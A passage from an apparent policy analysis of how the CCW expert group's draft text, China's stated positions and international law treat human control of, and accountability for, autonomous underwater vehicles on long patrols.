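The ICRC accepts judgment before launch only if the commander can foresee and limit the effects of the particular attack. Its delegate described a layered approach that would ban the autonomous weapons that are hardest to control and apply the same set of restrictions to all the rest, though the details would vary. The delegate noted that the GGE's text sets no maximum area or duration. The text therefore does not automatically exclude a month-long patrol, but the commander would have to foresee the effects of an attack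 made weeks after launch.

Stop Killer Robots demands meaningful human control. In a comment on the GGE's draft, it says a key part of that control is an adequate understanding of a weapon's effects "in their context of use", which depends on predictability and reliability, among other things. These terms do not explicitly forbid giving permission before launch, but a navy would find them very hard to meet with a classifier that performs poorly on unfamiliar ships, however carefully it drew the geofence.

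### The GGE's wording

The December 2025 draft requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures for achieving it, including limits on target types, duration and area. That phrase leaves room for decisions before launch. In 2025 the chair had asked delegates whether the phrase acknowledged that people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before the system selects a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

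In September the chair reversed the order of the phrase to "control and human judgment". Israel's delegate supported the change because the older phrase could suggest continuing human control over a weapon in operation. Pakistan's delegate disliked the new phrase because "control" without "human" before it might suggest that a machine could control itself. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair told the preparatory meeting a week later that the adopted report requires control and human judgment and specifies how people exercise them.

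Delegates still disagree about what that requirement means. Türkiye's delegate said that control need not be constant and that the phrase creates no new legal standard, according to the United Nations transcript of the closing session. Norway agreed that control need not be constant, but wanted people to remain able to act on a new judgment when circumstances change. A UUV that nobody can contact for a month could satisfy Türkiye's reading but not Norway's.

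### What China said about the limits

China's delegate commented on the chair's proposals in the same session. China wanted human control to be the core of the text, treated judgment as part of that control, and wanted to keep the clarification that control need not be constant. The delegate considered the references to scale of operation, duration and geographical scope in the list of measures too limiting, arguing that different battles call for different measures and that the real test is compliance with principles such as distinction. The delegate proposed keeping only the reference to types of targets.

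China thus supported naming the target class but objected to naming area and time. A submerged vehicle can apply area and time limits far more reliably than a limit on target class. American policy requires both area and time limits for autonomous weapons. China's objection does not mean that its navy omits them, since the delegate was arguing about what an international text should list.

The delegate also proposed the English sentence "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities should be incorporated as needed". This is weaker than China's 2022 condition that people be able to suspend an acceptable weapon "at any time". The delegate gave the example of small weapons that deactivate automatically after losing their connection. A UUV built that way would deactivate every time it dived, so the example suits small aerial drones better.

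Except for that English sentence, these remarks come from a machine transcript of interpreted speech. China also later joined the consensus on the report. The remarks are still the clearest recent evidence of its view. China supports human control as a principle but does not want the text to specify its main limits. China's public statements do not address whether a patrol is one attack, how old a commander's judgment may be, or what an officer must do when a vehicle is out of contact.

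### Who answers for a wrongful sinking

Suppose a UUV sinks a ferry in its third week at sea. Several people made decisions that contributed to the sinking.

| Who | What they decided | When they could be answerable | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Area, dates and target class | Ignored a known ferry route | The law judges planners by what they could know weeks earlier |
| Commander | Whether to give permission | Knew that the vehicle was likely to hit civilians | Can say that staff and testers gave assurances |
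| Duty officer ashore | Whether to send an abort order | Learned of the danger and did nothing | May have had no working link |
| Engineers and legal reviewers | Whether the vehicle was fit for use | Hid or ignored test failures | Secret records, and usually no part in the attack |
| The state | Whether to use such vehicles | Its forces broke the law, even without a crime | Somebody must prove whose vehicle it was |

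Few of these people would be criminally liable. Under Additional Protocol I, the gravest offences require wilful conduct, and launching an indiscriminate attack is a grave breach only if the attacker knows that it will cause excessive harm, so an honest mistake is usually not a crime. The same is true of a submarine captain who misidentifies a ship, so the vehicle creates only part of the problem. With the vehicle, however, there is no one who examined the target and can explain the decision. The vehicle's recorded data might be better evidence than a captain's memory, but only its owner is likely to recover it.

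Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) claims that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control. The claim is too strong for states, which the protocol makes responsible for all acts by members of their armed forces. It is more convincing for individuals, because each can truthfully say that their own contribution was small. Before the Review Conference, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch (2026) joined Stop Killer Robots in warning of an "erosion of accountability".

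It can be hard to hold a state responsible for an underwater attack. After an explosion sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan* in 2010 and killed 46 sailors, investigators had to raise the wreck and search the seabed for torpedo parts before they blamed North Korea. China never endorsed their conclusion. However, a court can sometimes hold a state responsible without proof of who laid a weapon. When mines damaged two British destroyers in the Corfu Channel in 1946, nobody proved who had laid them, but the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning. A state that knows its vehicle is loose near a shipping lane could face a similar argument. But China does not accept the court's compulsory jurisdiction, so a victim's government would normally need Beijing's consent to bring a case.

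The Lieber Institute considers outside oversight by the ICRC, UN fact-finding missions and the International Criminal Court to be limited. China has not joined the court. The court can still hear cases about crimes on board a ship registered in a member state such as Japan, but prosecutors would have to prove intent.

Under the December draft, states are to investigate incidents through effective internal mechanisms. The chair had shortened one of the later paragraphs, apparently one on accountability, so that it would not interfere "in internal matters", according to the United Nations transcript of 3 September. China's delegate had argued that week that countries understand responsibility and legal obligations differently, that these are internal affairs, and that no uniform standard is possible.

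### What a weapon review could show

Internal investigations are unlikely to become public, so the review before a weapon enters service matters more. Article 36 of the protocol requires this review but does not oblige China to publish the result. A few states have published their review procedures, but states almost always keep the results secret. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Chinese reviewers examined only the AJX002 vehicle or also the mines it lays and how they recognise a ship.

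A review also cannot replace judgment about a patrol. Reviewers examine a weapon in its expected use and may find it lawful if the commander keeps it away from fishing grounds, but somebody still has to know where the fishing boats are that week. The December draft calls for a new review only when a modification has a "significant impact" on targeting functions or effects, and Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete "significant". An update to recognition software that slightly lowers the alarm threshold might look minor to an engineer but double the false alarms.

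China could explain how it interprets its duties without revealing technical secrets. According to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, has written a field manual with scenarios for autonomous weapons on land, in the air and at sea, each with legal questions. China could publish its answers to the sea scenarios. They would show whether its lawyers think a commander may let a vehicle attack after a month without contact, and who would be responsible if it sank the wrong ship.
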